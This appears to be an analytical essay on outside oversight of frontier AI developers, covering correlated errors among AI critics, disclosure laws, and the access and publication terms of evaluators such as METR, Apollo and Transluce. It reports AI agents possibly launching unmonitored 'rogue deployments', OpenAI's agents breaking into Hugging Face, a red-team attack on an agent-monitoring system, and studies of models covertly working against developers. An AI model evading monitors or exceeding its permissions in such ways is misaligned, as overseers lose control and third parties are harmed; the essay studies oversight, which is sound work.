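AI criticism has improved some people's writing. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews, pointing out vague remarks and possible misunderstandings. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and assessors who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised ones more informative. This is good evidence that the comments improved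 the writing, but it doesn't show that the reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

Some older evidence about accuracy comes from debates between models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help. The debaters could quote from the story, which contained the answer, but disputes about dangerous capabilities can seldom be checked against such a text. One debater also has to defend the wrong answer, as a human devil's advocate sometimes does, and two copies of a model are unlikely to expose a mistake they both make.

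### Why five critics may be worth little more than one

Critics from different companies also make overlapping mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of different models are, after allowing for chance. It found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that AI judges favoured models that resembled them. The errors of OpenAI's grader would fit this pattern if the grader was one of OpenAI's own models, but a simpler explanation is that Claude refuses less bluntly.

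*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The best models available as reviewers may therefore be the most likely to miss the same errors.

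Adding more AI critics helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose each critic misses 30 percent of the flaws in capability assessments. If critics missed flaws independently, three together would miss less than 3 percent. But if 20 percent of flaws are of a kind that no current model notices, and each critic independently misses one in eight of the others, each still misses 30 percent overall, while three together miss just over 20 percent and a hundred would miss 20 percent.

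Averaging the critics' scores has the same limit. If the errors of n equally good critics have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent critics. Five critics with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The bank guidance has a similar warning about models that share data, assumptions or methods, because one error can affect them all.

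Extra critics can still be worthwhile if they cost little to run, since using three cut the share of missed flaws in the example from 30 percent to about 20. Giving critics different evidence would probably help more than adding a model from another developer. A critic with the raw transcripts or the system's settings might notice something the finished report leaves out.

A developer can find out how much its critics overlap by planting known errors in a draft and recording which ones each critic misses. If five critics all miss the same errors, the last four have added very little. People will also have to read some of the cases where every critic agrees, because a mistake that all the critics share would never appear among the disagreements.

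## Who may challenge: laws, contracts and evaluators inside companies

Outside critics usually need a developer's permission to see its raw transcripts, training records or system settings. Some laws now require developers to publish part of their evidence, and the European rules also call for outside evaluators. But contracts still determine most of what evaluators may see and say.

### What the laws demand

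The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and how large a safety margin it has allowed. The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. METR made a similar request of Anthropic in 2025. The report must also include test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

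Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exemptions. The first applies if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. This is a relative capability assessment and has the usual weakness of that method. The second applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as an open call lasting 20 working days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk. The officials who read the full argument may therefore be almost the only outsiders who can contest it.

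California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires results and disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, report their results and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require their involvement. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of material it redacted and give its reasons, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not require the developer to explain how the results for a particular model lead to its conclusion.

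New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its requirements close to California's, so it also mainly requires disclosure. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

Two more California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the evaluators. SB 813, as first proposed, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. Outsiders would then judge the models, but their reasoning might not be made public, and certifiers competing for developers' business might be tempted to be lenient. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would require disclosure by auditors but no new information about a model's dangers.

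In September 2026, leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent reviews. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, the Accord gives no clear instructions for conducting them. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its latest outside assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

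A lawsuit can force a company to disclose more than any of these rules can, because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents, though usually long after it has decided to release a model. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### The terms METR has worked under

None of these laws gives a particular evaluator the right to enter a company or publish what it finds there. METR has negotiated access and publication project by project, on terms that have varied considerably.

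| METR's work | What METR saw | The company's power over the text | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology review of gpt-oss, October 2025 | A draft study and unpublished training details | OpenAI approved the text | METR disclosed that it had removed one reference |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | No approval of the report, but each company chose which of its private facts to release | METR noted redactions it considered highly relevant |
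| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of its report | A veto, which Anthropic did not use | METR disclosed the veto |
| Assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | A wide range of internal data, and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not already public | That there were redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
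| Embedded team at Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing the content |
| Assessment at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Model versions and records from one large training run | OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports | Whether OpenAI made major redactions |

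The table has no payment column because payment doesn't vary. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

The terms have improved unevenly. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment argument, even though METR published it five days after Anthropic announced that it could not veto the embedded team's findings. Anthropic also had broader redaction rights over the acceleration project, possibly because that project began two months before the announcement. Readers therefore need to know which agreement applied to each METR review.

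A company's veto over publication affects how much a favourable review is worth, even when the company doesn't use it. If the company would have blocked a critical review, the favourable one is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public could never have seen a critical one. METR has published several critical reviews, which suggests that companies don't simply block every review that criticises them.

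METR can also describe redacted material without revealing it. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what the public version lacked: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not verify that claim, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing.

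### A pilot that companies could leave in silence

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

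METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR used those facts to write the public report. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft without asking for their approval, and made minor edits after they commented. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop.

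METR assessed the companies at a point in time rather than at the release of a particular model, and it plans to repeat the assessment. A review tied to releases would miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

Any company in METR's pilot could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. Suppose 20 companies join such an exercise, four of them would receive alarming findings, and two of those four withdraw. The public then sees alarming findings at two of 18 companies, or 11 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. There is no sign that any company withdrew from the pilot, but a withdrawal under these terms would not have been made public.

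METR acknowledged that needing good relationships with the companies had influenced its decisions. It accepted many redactions with little resistance, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim it couldn't solidly defend seems fair. The redactions are more concerning, because METR noted them publicly only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and readers can't check that judgement. METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

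### Six outsiders with desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that such evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on anonymous sources, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

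On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify this.

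Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR, in the highest tier, has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

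SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that advised on gpt-oss, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the February report, so outsiders have examined Anthropic's biological claims. But SecureBio's publication terms are the most restrictive, and it reviews the subject where mistakes could kill the most people. Secrecy is also easiest to justify on that subject, because a detailed criticism could show an attacker what to try.

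Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture's experience helping businesses and governments deploy AI will inform its evaluations. That work also gives Accenture an interest in its clients feeling safe buying AI.

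Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the comparison to criticize Anthropic. He pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with what employees write. A bank also can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both may be right, since six people can find real problems in the parts they have time to examine but can't vouch for the rest.

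### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Their agreements differ, and none seems to match the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits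 its conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of these agreements and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results on such models, so the public would not learn from Transluce if one had behaved worse than the released models.

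METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It would set its own priorities within that run. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, but he welcomes the extra help and calls all four assessors credible.

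Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors embedded at OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with anyone the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

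More limited access has already produced findings. METR's *Updates* records that in October one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, finished a three-week attack on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. The testers needed permission to attack one system and enough time to do it, but they did not need most of the information an employee can see.

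### Secrets, verdicts and evidence

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping attack techniques and training methods out of published reports. Evaluators who work at several companies could also accidentally carry secrets between them. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

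Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the details of unreleased models open only to the researchers directly involved. The embedded team at Anthropic works under similar restrictions and keeps its information even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects secrets, but it may also hide the team's work from the colleagues best able to notice a mistake in it.

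The same fact can be both a trade secret and the main evidence about a danger, as with much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. If that evidence stays private, the public can only accept or reject the evaluator's verdict.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She says the science of losing control of AI is so young that companies seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute, and that auditors don't yet have a standard to audit against. She therefore wants investigators to work like scientists and test many hypotheses. If they published the evidence, readers would still have to trust that they weren't lying, but could judge for themselves what it meant.

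Cotra expects three benefits. Competing companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they can rarely discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from moving fast, could take part in setting standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

Her last point is the strongest, because without evidence readers can't tell an independent verdict from a company's own. But her approach works best where developers lose little by publishing. She concedes that trade secrets rule out full transparency. Her example of good practice is METR's report on the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and even that report left out the investigators' prompts and code. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though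 the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

More access doesn't guarantee better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure evaluators use their access to produce something useful. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said those agents had much worse judgement than people.

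### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. At least two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang thought the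 dismissals would discourage remaining staff from raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not published what the three did.

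The public evidence doesn't show which account is true. A company can have a genuine rule about confidential information and still enforce it more strictly against people it finds troublesome. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't, since METR is among the November assessors. Nobody has measured whether employees have become more reluctant to talk to evaluators, though some probably have.

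The dismissals also show a gap in the law. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who confides in METR may have only the protection that METR's contract provides. METR's proposals in October included private interviews with staff. In such a contract, the company could promise not to retaliate against employees who answer an evaluator's questions truthfully, and could allow the evaluator to disclose that a source had lost their job.

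### Independent of the company but not of one another

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence should mean. They wanted evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. A consulting firm that sells help with AI could find the second condition hard to meet. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the company may hope for another offer, which could weaken that independence.

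METR is in a stronger position financially. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Only AI companies can give METR the access it needs, and its admissions about the Frontier Risk Report show that this dependence can affect what it publishes.

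Evaluators that are independent of a company can also have ties to one another. METR's donors include Britain's AISI, which has used METR's data to check its own estimates. METR and Redwood jointly investigated the Hugging Face attack and tested OpenAI's monitoring. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in that investigation and worked at Redwood for a long time, is now on METR's staff list. People also move between evaluators and developers. Korbak and Balesni worked at AISI and Apollo when they led a well-known 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning.

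These ties are real, but the claim that they cause groupthink is conjecture. In experiments, closeness alone has been a poor predictor of bad group decisions. No published study seems to have given evaluators from different backgrounds the same evidence about an AI model and compared their answers. The likely direction of a shared error is also unclear. People who took the job because they fear losing control of AI may see danger too readily, while people who need a company's goodwill may understate it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

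There is also some evidence against groupthink at METR. Most of its project team came to believe that research at Anthropic had accelerated, although they had expected the opposite, and its staff disagree with one another in public. But the people disagreeing already think that loss of control is a central danger. Someone who doubts that, or who thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to the real world, is less likely to apply for a job there.

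Using several evaluators helps only if some of them answer the same question. OpenAI has divided the work among its four evaluators, so readers will have few chances to compare their answers. Apollo and METR may overlap, since both will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed.

The practical reply is that very few people can do this work. METR lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, and six people at Anthropic equal more than a fifth of that number. Anthropic's first requirement for an evaluator is deep expertise, including knowing how a test can fail when a model only pretends to be well-behaved. Excluding everyone who has shared funders, employers or friends with the field would leave hardly anyone who could run such a test.

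That reply is persuasive about running tests but less so about judging arguments. A survey methodologist who had never trained a model could have noticed that "under 50 percent" was the lowest answer Anthropic offered its staff. An evaluator could add one or two such people to a team of specialists, show everyone the same evidence and ask each person to write down an estimate and reasons privately before the group talks. If the newcomers' estimates matched the specialists', there would be less reason to worry that shared circles had skewed the specialists' judgment. Where the estimates differed, the evaluator could use the written reasons to decide which evidence to examine again.
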